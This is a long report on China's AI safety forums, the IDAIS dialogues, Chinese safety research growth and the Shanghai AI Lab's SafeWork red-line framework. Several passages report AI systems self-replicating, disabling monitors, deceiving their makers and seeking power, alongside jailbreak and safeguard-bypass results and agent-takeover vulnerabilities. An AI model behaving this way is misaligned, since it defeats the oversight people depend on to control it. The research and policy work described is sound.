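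Much of the rest was about other kinds of *anquan*, despite the title. An executive of the social media company Weibo worried that AI might disrupt "the order of public opinion". Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the security company 360, said his team had found 23 vulnerabilities in the AI agent OpenClaw and ten related products. Those flaws could let an attacker take over an agent with access to someone's files, so they matter for misuse, but an agent without them could still pursue the wrong goal.

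The newspaper gave more prominence to a dispute with the American company Anthropic. The company had acknowledged putting tracking code into its programming tool Claude Code to stop others from copying its models, and a Chinese government database had warned users of a "backdoor". An unnamed security expert at the symposium called this a case of Western double standards. John Higgins, the only foreign speaker in the article, suggested direct talks among AI laboratories, governments, companies and universities to reduce such misunderstandings.

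### Beijing and Shanghai compared

The surviving accounts cover Shanghai, where Concordia AI holds its own forum, more than Beijing. From May to September 2026, Concordia AI published four newsletter posts about WAIC or work it had launched there, and none with either Beijing conference in the headline. It published nothing in June, when the BAAI Conference met. Some of the safety debate's apparent move from Beijing to Shanghai may therefore reflect a change in who recorded it.

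WAIC drew the highest-ranking officials. The premier opened it in 2024 and 2025, and the DigiChina collection by Arcesati and others covers a conference at which Xi himself gave the keynote. The Zhongguancun Forum is not far behind, because Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. BAAI had a vice-minister in 2023, but neither Synced's account of the 2024 opening nor BAAI's 2026 press release names any official. BAAI would probably have mentioned a minister if one had come, although it was writing for foreign readers and may have thought that Turing laureates would impress them more.

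The rank of the officials at an opening ceremony is a poor guide to the safety sessions. Concordia AI's 2024 forum in Shanghai opened with a deputy secretary-general of the city government, an official who ranked well below the vice-minister who had spoken at BAAI's opening the year before. The more important difference is that WAIC also has a diplomatic meeting. Concordia AI reports that at the 2024 meeting, ministers and other representatives of more than 30 countries discussed minimum standards for AI safety.

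Shanghai also had many foreign speakers. WAIC as a whole had 432 in 2026, about 28 per cent of its experts, and at least ten of the 26 speakers at the 2024 safety forum worked outside China. Diffie and Andrew Barto, both Americans, gave the two opening keynotes at BAAI in 2026. Barto is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In 2024 BAAI had speakers from OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley. Neither BAAI nor the Zhongguancun Forum has a published total that would allow a fair comparison.

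Three of the 17 prepared talks (18 per cent) at the 2024 Shanghai forum described technical work. The share for Beijing cannot be calculated without a list of talks from a safety session. BAAI's openings were more technical than the Shanghai forum, but they were not about safety, so they do not show how technical Beijing's safety talks were.

Beijing has many people who work on AI safety. Concordia AI names eight founding members of CnAISDA, the association that ran the safety plenary in Shanghai in 2025. Six are in Beijing: BAAI, Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and another government think tank. The other two, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, are in Shanghai. The association still held its first major public event at WAIC, presumably because foreign delegations and the press were already going there.

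### Was BAAI's conference more like a scientific workshop?

Because BAAI is a research institute, its speakers in 2024 and 2026 included people who train models for a living and could discuss self-improvement or agents from experience. However, BAAI used its openings to present results it was proud of. With 10,000 people in the hall and five million online, the audience was not suited to unfinished work, which researchers bring to workshops for criticism.

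The new academic conference at WAIC selects papers from open submissions, so Shanghai now has a stronger claim to scientific procedure in this respect, but that does not show how many of the papers concern safety. A small technical session at the BAAI Conference could have been much closer to a workshop than either the opening ceremony or the Shanghai forums, and it would also have been the part reporters were least likely to cover.

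The small safety meeting that BAAI is known to have supported took place outside its conference. In March 2024, BAAI partnered with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, on the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Bengio, Hinton and Yao attended. They had the expertise for a technical workshop, but they published a call for red lines addressed to people outside the meeting.

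## Who spoke, who invited them, and what did famous names add?

Several scientists who signed the call for red lines in Beijing in March 2024 had spoken at the BAAI Conference nine months earlier, and others spoke at WAIC that July. The debate on frontier risk at China's conferences has relied heavily on a few such people.

The table lists the main speakers and their documented appearances on stage, in person or by video. An asterisk marks people who appear in more than one year. A dash means only that no appearance is documented. The Zhongguancun Forum has no entries because it is unclear who, if anyone, spoke there about frontier risk.

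| Speaker | Base and type of post | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao* | China, scientist | BAAI | WAIC | WAIC | WAIC (chair of its academic conference) |
| Xue Lan* | China, governance scholar | – | WAIC | WAIC | WAIC |
| Zhou Bowen* | China, head of a state-backed laboratory | – | WAIC | WAIC | WAIC |
| Zhang Ya-Qin* | China, scientist and former company president | BAAI | BAAI, WAIC | – | – |
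| Brian Tse* | China, head of Concordia AI | BAAI (on the advance list) | WAIC (moderator) | – | – |
| Zeng Yi | China, scientist | – | WAIC | – | – |
| Zheng Nanning | China, scientist | – | – | WAIC | – |
| Yu Xiaohui | China, state think tank | – | – | WAIC | – |
| Huo Fupeng | China, official | – | – | WAIC | – |
| Yoshua Bengio* | Abroad, scientist | – | WAIC | WAIC | WAIC |
| Geoffrey Hinton* | Abroad, scientist | BAAI | – | WAIC | – |
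| Stuart Russell* | Abroad, scientist | BAAI | – | WAIC | – |
| Max Tegmark | Abroad, scientist | BAAI | – | – | – |
| Sam Altman | Abroad, company | BAAI | – | – | – |
| Dawn Song | Abroad, scientist | – | WAIC | – | – |
| Chris Meserole | Abroad, industry body | – | WAIC | – | – |
| Matt Sheehan | Abroad, think tank | – | WAIC | – | – |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Abroad, UN official | – | – | – | WAIC |

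Xue, Zhou and Bengio appear every year since 2024. Zeng Yi appears only once, although he is a regular at other meetings on the subject. The officials change from year to year, presumably because they come as representatives of their offices.

The table probably overstates how often speakers returned, because conference write-ups name the famous guests first. Concordia AI named five people first in its account of the 2026 forum, and three of them had also spoken at its 2024 forum. More than 20 people took part in 2026, and newcomers may have made up a much larger share of the others.

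These regulars were also a tiny share of WAIC's guests. China Daily's *Who they are* (2025) counts more than 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions that year, including 215 industry leaders and 12 winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal.

Many of the same people also work together outside China. Ten of the 14 steering committee members for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* are on record as taking part in the Chinese conferences: Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark, Meserole, Tse, Xue, Yao, Zhang and Zhou. The report's principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt a system.

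### Who does the inviting

Invitations seem to follow existing relationships. Ten of the 26 speakers at Concordia AI's 2024 forum came from four institutions: the Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. Concordia AI also supplied the moderator for all five discussions, so it chose the questions as well as the guests.

The partners in its closed 2025 workshop on early warning included two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. Robert Trager, who spoke in 2024, co-directs one of the Oxford groups, and Xue directs one of the Tsinghua centres. The forum may have led to the workshop, or both may have come about because the people involved already knew each other.

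Xue's institute has its own link to the United Nations. At one of its forums, apparently in 2025, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University announced that the university had just signed a memorandum with the institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG reported. A project hub of the university helped organise the institute's forum at WAIC in 2026. More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities and companies attended, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

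Organisers like these can find speakers, but they need an official host for permission and standing. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, organised the 2025 plenary on scientific frontiers with an academic alliance and the government of Xuhui, the Shanghai district where it took place. Zhou held a public conversation there with Hinton, and a vice-minister of science gave a speech. A vice-minister would have much less reason to attend a laboratory's own seminar. A Chinese audience can also infer from his presence that the subject is acceptable.

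Foreign guests bring attention, partly because they are scarce. Graham Webster, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, attended in 2025 and says in Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that the vast majority of people there looked to be Chinese. His interviewer nevertheless asked about Bengio, Hinton and Eric Schmidt, and noted that the Financial Times had called such guests luminaries.

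This arrangement gives a few organisations a lot of influence over what the audience hears. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo points out that the Shanghai AI Lab develops frontier models, receives government support, has commercial operations and might one day evaluate its competitors' models. The lab also helps decide who speaks about safety. Someone who thought its tests were poor might find it harder to get an invitation, though there is no known case of this.

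### The dialogues, from Ditchley Park to Shanghai

Many of the regulars also meet in private at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit. FAR.AI ran it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*.

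The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement and lists its 19 signatories. Only four worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang.

They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, because otherwise governments wouldn't know what existed. Outside auditors would check the developers' security and the safety of their models. If a system crossed a red line, its owners would have to shut down every copy immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before deployment, that their models wouldn't cross a red line.

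The signatories also asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, compared with the 10 per cent that Zhang Ya-Qin later proposed in Shanghai.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, had far more Chinese participation, with 13 of about 25 signatories working in China. The signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The scientists spent the next day presenting these red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic.

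The third meeting was in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* begins with the expectation that AI will surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and perhaps much sooner. The signatories proposed international agreements for emergencies, a framework for developers to give assurances of safety, and research on how to check those assurances. The phrase "global public good" was already in the Ditchley statement.

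The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, held the fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Tse signed the statement, along with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to Concordia AI.

The Shanghai statement was more urgent in tone. At Ditchley the signatories had warned that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether", while in Shanghai they saw both the "capability and propensity" to undermine control in some existing systems. Propensity means that a system tends to do this, not only that it can. If testers order a model to reach a goal no matter what and it disables its monitor, that is evidence of capability. To show propensity, the model would have to do it without such pressure, in conditions like normal use.

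The statement gives examples, but its claim covers only "some AI systems", and elsewhere the signatories still said that advanced *future* systems may escape control. The Ditchley statement also included warnings that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades and that people could already easily get around developers' safety filters. The main change was that the signatories now had experimental evidence about loss of control.

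They asked for testing before release and monitoring afterwards, for AI that is safe by design, and for "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Verifying a red line is harder than agreeing to it. To check compliance with a ban on AI deceiving its makers, for example, an inspector would need a test for deception that a deceptive system could not pass.

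The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. The statement in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories wanted models with dangerous cyber abilities to be tested before release, and delayed if the results justified it. They wanted a legal compact to set the thresholds because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They also wanted trusted defenders to get early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

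For biology, the signatories recommended requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders. They also recommended that developers of open-weight models try removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data, since users can strip out safeguards added later. They thought this filtering would slow the spread of such knowledge but not stop it for good.

Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, became one of the "broader" risks of which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The emphasis on cyberattacks may simply reflect how good models had become at hacking. It may also be tactical. The signatories addressed the United States and China by name, and Alvin Wang Graylin left WAIC that July thinking Chinese regulators would be more receptive to cooperating against malicious users than to proposals about loss of control.

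### Which came first, the dialogue or the stage?

The BAAI Conference in June 2023 took place four months before the IDAIS meeting at Ditchley. Three of the four IDAIS founders, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, had been at the conference. Tegmark and Zhang Hongjiang, who were also on the BAAI programme, signed the Ditchley statement too. However, the Ditchley meeting was timed for the British summit and its organisers were in the West, so it would probably have happened without the BAAI forum, though perhaps with fewer Chinese signatories.

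At least seven of the 26 speakers at the Shanghai forum in July 2024 had already signed an IDAIS statement. Tino Cuéllar spoke in Shanghai first and signed a statement in Venice that September.

In 2025 the dialogue ended the day before WAIC opened. Yao, Russell, Zhou and Gillian Hadfield, a law and policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, attended the dialogue and then made up four of the five members of a panel at WAIC's Main Forum. Scientists who might not travel across the world for a ten-minute speech may do so for a week of meetings with colleagues, so each event made it easier to attract participants to the other.

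The eight people who appear most often in accounts of these events (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhou, Zeng, Hinton, Bengio and Russell) have all taken part in at least one dialogue. They may have settled on shared wording there a few days before a WAIC panel, so their agreement on the panel is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it appears.

### Hinton and the officials

Hinton's trip in July 2025 is the clearest case of a speaker's fame helping him meet senior officials. Before the conference he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Yao, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive and the fifth member of the Main Forum panel, were also at the meeting. During the conference Hinton met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, and other officials from the ministry.

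Concordia AI thinks this was Hinton's first visit to China. If so, he must have taken part in the 2023 BAAI forum and the 2024 Beijing dialogue remotely.

The official accounts of both meetings are polite and general. Chen said that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety, and his visitors agreed that progress had to come with safety. Long said that China attached great importance to both development and safety. Hinton told him that AI had to stay under human control, and that safety was a promising subject for cooperation because it required effort from every country.

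Neither account mentions which risks they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he spoke about it at length in public that week. That seems right, but it is much harder to tell whether he changed anyone's mind, because Chen had announced the Shanghai Declaration on AI governance a year earlier and Chinese leaders were already calling for "controllable" AI in 2024.

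Fame provided access, since a young researcher with the same message would not have got either meeting. The officials benefited too, because a Nobel laureate who comes to discuss safety makes the host look responsible, whether or not the host acts on his advice.

### Did the names make the subject respectable?

Endorsement by senior scientists arguably makes it easier to raise the risk of a machine takeover, a worry that can look foolish, especially to a supervisor or a ministry that wants practical results. If Yao and Hinton take the danger seriously, a student can cite them in a research proposal and an official can cite them in a memo, even without having studied their arguments.

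This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. No Chinese researcher is known to have said that one of these speakers led them to work on safety. Huang Tiejun of BAAI sounded relaxed about regulation in June 2023, but in March 2024 he signed the Beijing red lines alongside Bengio, Hinton and Yao. They may have persuaded him, or he may have signed partly because BAAI was a partner in the meeting.

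His colleague Wang Zhongyuan signed the same statement, which would prohibit AI that improves itself autonomously. But in June 2026 he sat on the BAAI panel that welcomed self-improving AI. The two positions are compatible if people supervise the improvement.

Zheng Nanning may have felt more comfortable giving his warning in 2025 because Hinton and Bengio were speaking at the same forum. But they could hardly have added to the standing he already had from briefing the Politburo.

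Prestige also adds weight to the views of speakers who aren't worried about AI. Yann LeCun, who has a Turing Award as Hinton does, told the BAAI audience in 2023 that AI would not escape and take over the world, so an audience can't choose between the two by their prizes.

Hosts can also use a famous guest for a purpose other than his own. The Xuhui government wrote the account of the 2025 plenary in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). It leads with a picture of Hinton and Zhou and calls their dialogue "thought-provoking". It then describes how AI will transform science and lists seven areas in which the Shanghai AI Lab announced results, including "security technology architectures". The account contains no warning from Hinton, so its readers would have learned little about what worried him.

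Famous scientists such as Hinton and Yao can get officials to listen, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Several people told Graylin in 2026 that AI diplomacy lacked a figure like Henry Kissinger, with standing in both Washington and Beijing.

### The younger people and the companies

The evidence partly supports a sceptical view of these forums, that the same senior figures warn each other every year while the people who will build the next systems are absent. The four founders of IDAIS were still leading it in London in 2026. No Chinese model companies spoke at the 2024 Shanghai forum, and according to Graylin, developers at Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as following government rules.

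China Daily reports that WAIC 2026 had more than 40 youth events, with 1,030 young participants and over 60 start-up projects led by founders born in the 1990s and 2000s. These figures are about business and don't show whether any of the participants went to a talk on safety.

Younger researchers also took part in the safety sessions, alongside the better-known speakers. In 2024, the research panel included Shao Jing, who led the Shanghai AI Lab's team on large-model safety, and Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University. Yang also signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich, signed the Ditchley and Venice statements and was the only student on either list. Hardly any press accounts mention these three researchers.

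The companies were more willing to sign statements than to appear at the 2024 forum. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing red lines. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot signed any of the first three statements. By 2026, Triolo saw major Chinese developers alongside safety institutions in workshops and policy discussions at WAIC, so the companies may have begun taking part.

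### Which Western laboratories came?

Western laboratories were most visible at BAAI. Altman spoke there by video in 2023, and that year's advance programme listed Olah of Anthropic. The laboratories returned in 2024, but their known talks were about building models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three leading Western developers, had no speakers at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in 2024. Their nearest representative was Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Hugging Face sent Irene Solaiman, its head of global policy, who argued that openness helps safety because outside scientists can examine the work.

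It is unclear which of these companies sent staff to WAIC in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and is an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI but not an employee, signed the Shanghai statement that week. His signature did not commit xAI to the red lines. Sam Bowman of Anthropic had signed the Venice statement the year before, but that was in Italy, where an American company's involvement needed less explanation than it would have in China.

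In its report on Concordia AI's 2026 forum, the state broadcaster did not name the foreign companies that took part. At least one proposal from a Western laboratory reached WAIC secondhand, when Triolo told his panel about an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American industry body that would regulate its own members.

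## Did the forums help build a research community in China?

By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from about six in 2023. Much of this growth would probably have happened without the forums. Output had more than doubled before Concordia AI held its Shanghai forum in July 2024, and the Chinese researchers on the forum's technical panels came from institutions that were already publishing on safety.

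### Counting papers and groups

The figures come from a database that Concordia AI keeps for its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. For the spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI counted safety research on large models and on AI models for science, but not on smaller models. The subjects range from alignment and tests for dangerous abilities to watermarks for AI-generated text, and a paper on watermarks counts as much as one on loss of control.

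The latest figure comes from the notes to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in China that July and took his numbers from the same database.

| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | Concordia AI |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

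The rows may not be comparable. Labenz says China produced "a couple of papers a month" in 2023 and that output has since risen more than tenfold, while Concordia AI's own average of six a month implies a rise of eight to ten times. Labenz may have been speaking loosely, or Concordia AI may have changed the database since 2024. He also estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, which is too wide a range to tell how far behind China is.

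The count of research groups is harder to use, since stricter criteria had cut Concordia AI's list of key groups from 13 to 11 by May 2024. Concordia AI dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua that worked under the same professor, and added four. As output grows, more groups will also pass the fixed threshold of three papers, which raises the count even if nobody new has entered the field.

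Most of the 11 groups were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Eight had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2 per cent in the field. Concordia AI took this as a sign that the groups' safety research would be good. It is also a sign that established scientists were moving into safety, since the honours covered their whole careers and may have been for work on other subjects.

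The forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* gives a bleaker account of the early years. Its author knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment work, and the group's founder was paying for everything out of pocket. The post and the database can both be right, because Concordia AI's count includes people who study attacks on chatbots, and they may have no interest in whether a future system will share its makers' goals.

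By 2025, AI safety research in China had spread well beyond the institutions that appear most often at the forums. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* highlights papers from that summer by researchers at Zhejiang University, South China University of Technology and Hangzhou Dianzi University, among others. The South China University of Technology team tried to protect open-weight models against harmful retraining by teaching a model to give irrelevant, harmless answers to harmful requests. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions might get a coffee recipe. An attacker who then retrains the model to comply also damages its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it much less useful to them.

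Another team, from five universities including Peking, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton, tested models that design proteins. Its attacks got past the safeguards up to 70 per cent of the time. These are specialised technical papers with international co-authors, as one would expect from a working research field.

### Money, jobs and training

Chinese safety researchers are usually professors and their students. Labenz points out that China lacks the small non-profits that started much of the Western safety field, where a few people with an unpopular idea could pursue it for years with one rich patron's support. He asked one professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did.

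A lack of money is a large part of the reason. In ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026), a former Beijing resident writes that caring about AI risk there is "more of a hobby" than a career. Many talented people would have liked to work on it full-time, but there were only a handful of jobs outside an underfunded PhD track.

Two laws from 2016 limit what private donors can do about this. The Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and steers money towards causes the state already approves of. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities supervise them. According to research that ChinaTalk cites, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80 to 90 per cent of their money abroad to raising that share within China.

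China also has less philanthropic money. Its charities received about $21 billion in 2023, 77 per cent of it from companies, compared with $557 billion for charities in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. To match that, Chinese donors would have to put between 1 and 3 per cent of all their giving into the field.

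A speech by Geoffrey Hinton may persuade a student that loss of control matters, but a forum can't do much to provide the supervisor, stipend and eventual job the student still needs. The conferences bring possible employers and officials into the same building, so they may have helped some individuals. But after three years of forums, there was still no career path for students who wanted to work on these problems.

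The state fills part of the gap, although none of the large state-backed institutions works mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database, but it also builds its own models. CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own and relies on its member institutions' employees.

Companies have recently started hiring AI safety researchers. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit Seed announced an "Alignment and Preparedness" team and began looking for ten researchers, mainly for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what its model builders have. *ByteDance thành lập bộ phận chuyên trách an toàn AI*, by Vietnam's public broadcaster VOV,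 reports that Chinese model developers had previously treated safety work as part of general compliance.

Both reports describe Seed as the first leading Chinese laboratory with a separate team of this kind. That may be true of Seed, but another ByteDance team, Responsible AI, was already among Concordia AI's 11 key groups in 2024. Ten posts is very few for a company of ByteDance's size, though it would add noticeably to the "handful" that ChinaTalk describes. Both reports emphasise the growing abilities of AI agents, which can now plan and carry out tasks themselves, and neither connects the decision with a forum.

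The most promising training scheme is a safety hub that Tsinghua University's College of AI launched in Beijing a couple of days before WAIC 2026. The hub's founders want to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, and one board member is a European professor who is moving to Beijing. Labenz attended the launch, where speakers named two Western centres, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, as examples to follow. Labenz did not note any speaker crediting WAIC.

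Labenz found no English-language coverage of the hub's launch. If the hub were mainly for show, its founders would presumably have wanted foreigners to hear about it, so the lack of coverage makes the hub better evidence of a research community than a well-publicised plenary would be. But the hub is new, and its value will depend on how many students it trains and whether they find jobs.

### Which came first?

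Concordia AI published its count of nearly 15 papers a month on 14 May 2024, seven weeks before its forum in Shanghai, so the forum can't have started the growth. It doesn't seem to have sped it up either. In the table, monthly output doubled about every five months between mid-2023 and early 2024, then about every 15 months until mid-2026. The comparison is rough because small numbers double easily, and most of the absolute increase came after the forum. Still, the available figures include no sudden jump that would need a forum to explain it.

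The researchers on stage had also begun working on safety before the forum. Yang Yaodong of Peking University had published on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects a stronger model's answers. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The Shanghai AI Lab, which sent Shao Jing and Qiao Yu, had released a test set of more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm.

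Xiong Deyi's laboratory at Tianjin University had built tests for self-awareness and power-seeking in language models. A professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Zhang Zhuosheng worked, had joined an international team to study the risks of AI agents in scientific research. Concordia AI had described all this work in its May report before it chose the forum's speakers, so it probably invited people whose papers it already knew.

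The BAAI forum of June 2023 is harder to rule out. Papers became much more common from about November that year, which would fit projects that researchers started over the summer. But the database begins in April 2023, only about two months before the forum, which is too short a period to establish the earlier trend. The timing fits other explanations equally well, including the release of GPT-4 in March and the British summit and first IDAIS meeting in the autumn.

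Some of BAAI's leaders were interested in AI safety before the 2023 forum. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang had both endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment, and Zhang had discussed it with him at a Chinese AI conference. The forum gave these leaders a bigger audience.

Sheehan, who spoke at the 2024 forum, thinks momentum on AI safety began in China's elite technical community and then spread to policy circles. If so, the forums may have mattered more for officials than for researchers. Researchers can read the paper on a new alignment method, while officials are more likely to hear about it from a scientist at a conference.

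A better test would compare groups that had published about the same amount by mid-2024 and check whether those with a speaker at a forum later published more than the others. Concordia AI's database has much of the information needed. Even then, the forums might not explain a difference, because organisers tend to invite groups that are already on the rise, and these would probably have published more anyway.

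### Other reasons for the growth

The spread of large models explains a lot of the growth in Concordia AI's database, partly because of what Concordia AI counts. For example, a Tsinghua group and the company RealAI studied whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Concordia AI counts that paper as frontier safety research, but it would not count the same experiment on a small image classifier. As researchers across China moved from small models to large ones, some entered the database without becoming more worried about AI.

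The size of this effect depends on the share of safety papers among all Chinese papers on large models. If that share stayed the same while the total grew ninefold, the safety count rose because the whole field grew. A rising share would be much better evidence that researchers' priorities had changed.

Chinese regulation also created demand for safety work. Companies must get onto a government list before launching an AI product to the public, and the list has more than 6,000 approved companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. A small industry of vendors now helps applicants. Applicants need tests and models trained to refuse forbidden requests, and researchers can publish papers on this work. One of the Shanghai AI Lab's early benchmarks tested for Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness.

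This explanation works well for research on harmful content and on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It is less convincing for research on self-replication or power-seeking, which a company hardly needs to get a chatbot approved. That part of the growth more likely came from the researchers' own worries or from the international literature.

The influence of Western literature on Chinese safety research is easy to trace. Labenz found close Western counterparts for many of the Chinese papers he examined, including work on deception and on models that detect when they are being tested. One paper, with Zhou Bowen as senior author, starts from a Western research programme on AI with guaranteed safety, a hope Max Tegmark had described in Beijing in 2023. At the Tsinghua launch, presenters credited the UK AI Security Institute and several American and British safety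 organisations on their slides. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads the American safety debate and sends the company a daily report.

Researchers could get all of this from the internet, and they had ordinary academic reasons to use it. Papers at the leading international machine-learning conferences help a career, and safety had become an active topic there. Speaking on a WAIC panel brings a professor attention, but universities give it much less weight than a publication when deciding on promotions.

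The research itself shows one possible trace of the scientists' dialogues. In December 2024, nine months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing called for a red line against self-replication, researchers published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. The title would have meant little without some earlier call for such a line. "Red line" is also a common phrase in Chinese politics, so the link is suggestive at best. But such meetings could plausibly affect research in this way, by giving people a specific claim to test.

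### SafeWork and its red lines

Zhou Bowen announced the Shanghai AI Lab's SafeWork programme at WAIC 2025. According to Concordia AI, it includes a platform for training safe models and SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that handles text and images, as well as the code-verification project and the risk framework. The laboratory trained R1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe behaviour, and claims that the model developed "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities". These claimed abilities are close to the top rung of the ladder Zhou described in 2024, though the model's written reflections may not guide its answers.

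The framework is more relevant to other developers. It guides them through identifying a risk, setting thresholds, testing, reducing the risk, and deciding who is responsible. It analyzes each danger by the setting in which people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which ability would make the harm possible. The setting matters because an ability that is harmless in a closed test may be dangerous in an agent with access to a bank account.

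Two lines, yellow and red, then divide the results into three zones. In the green zone, below the yellow line, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, beyond the red line, the developer has to suspend development, release, or both. For example, a developer might put a model in the yellow zone if it can copy itself to another computer only when testers give it the passwords, and in the red zone if it obtains the passwords itself and evades attempts to stop it.

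The accompanying technical report put all 18 models it tested in the green or yellow zones. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or AI research without human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models reached it for self-replication or deception, while most other models stayed in the green zone. The report could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study.

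These results seem to contradict the December 2024 paper, which reported that AI systems had already crossed the red line for self-replication. The two teams must have drawn the line in different places or tested for different things. So scientists can agree on a red line against self-replication and still disagree about whether a particular model has crossed it.

In September 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab released a study that placed 21 models in situations where copying themselves would be useful, such as when a computer system was under heavy load or the model was losing the resources it needed to run. The models weren't told to replicate, so the study tested their propensity to do so as well as their capability. The researchers recorded whether each model saw a need to act, decided to replicate, succeeded, and checked that the copy had solved the problem. Concordia AI reports that more than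 half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

A 2026 version of the technical report has more on agents and harder tests, including 17 new complex cyberattack scenarios. It found that the latest reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. More surprisingly, it found that contaminating just 1 to 5 per cent of the data made models dishonest in unrelated areas. That is few enough bad examples for a developer to miss. The researchers also studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools, and watched agents such as OpenClaw interact in online communities.

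SafeWork is the research most likely to have come out of a forum. Zhou proposed yellow and red lines at WAIC in 2024. His laboratory sent four people to Concordia AI's forum the next day, and a year later the two organisations published a framework together. However, it is unclear how the collaboration began. Concordia AI was already following the laboratory's papers before the forum, and both organisations run events at WAIC, so they had plenty of other opportunities to meet.

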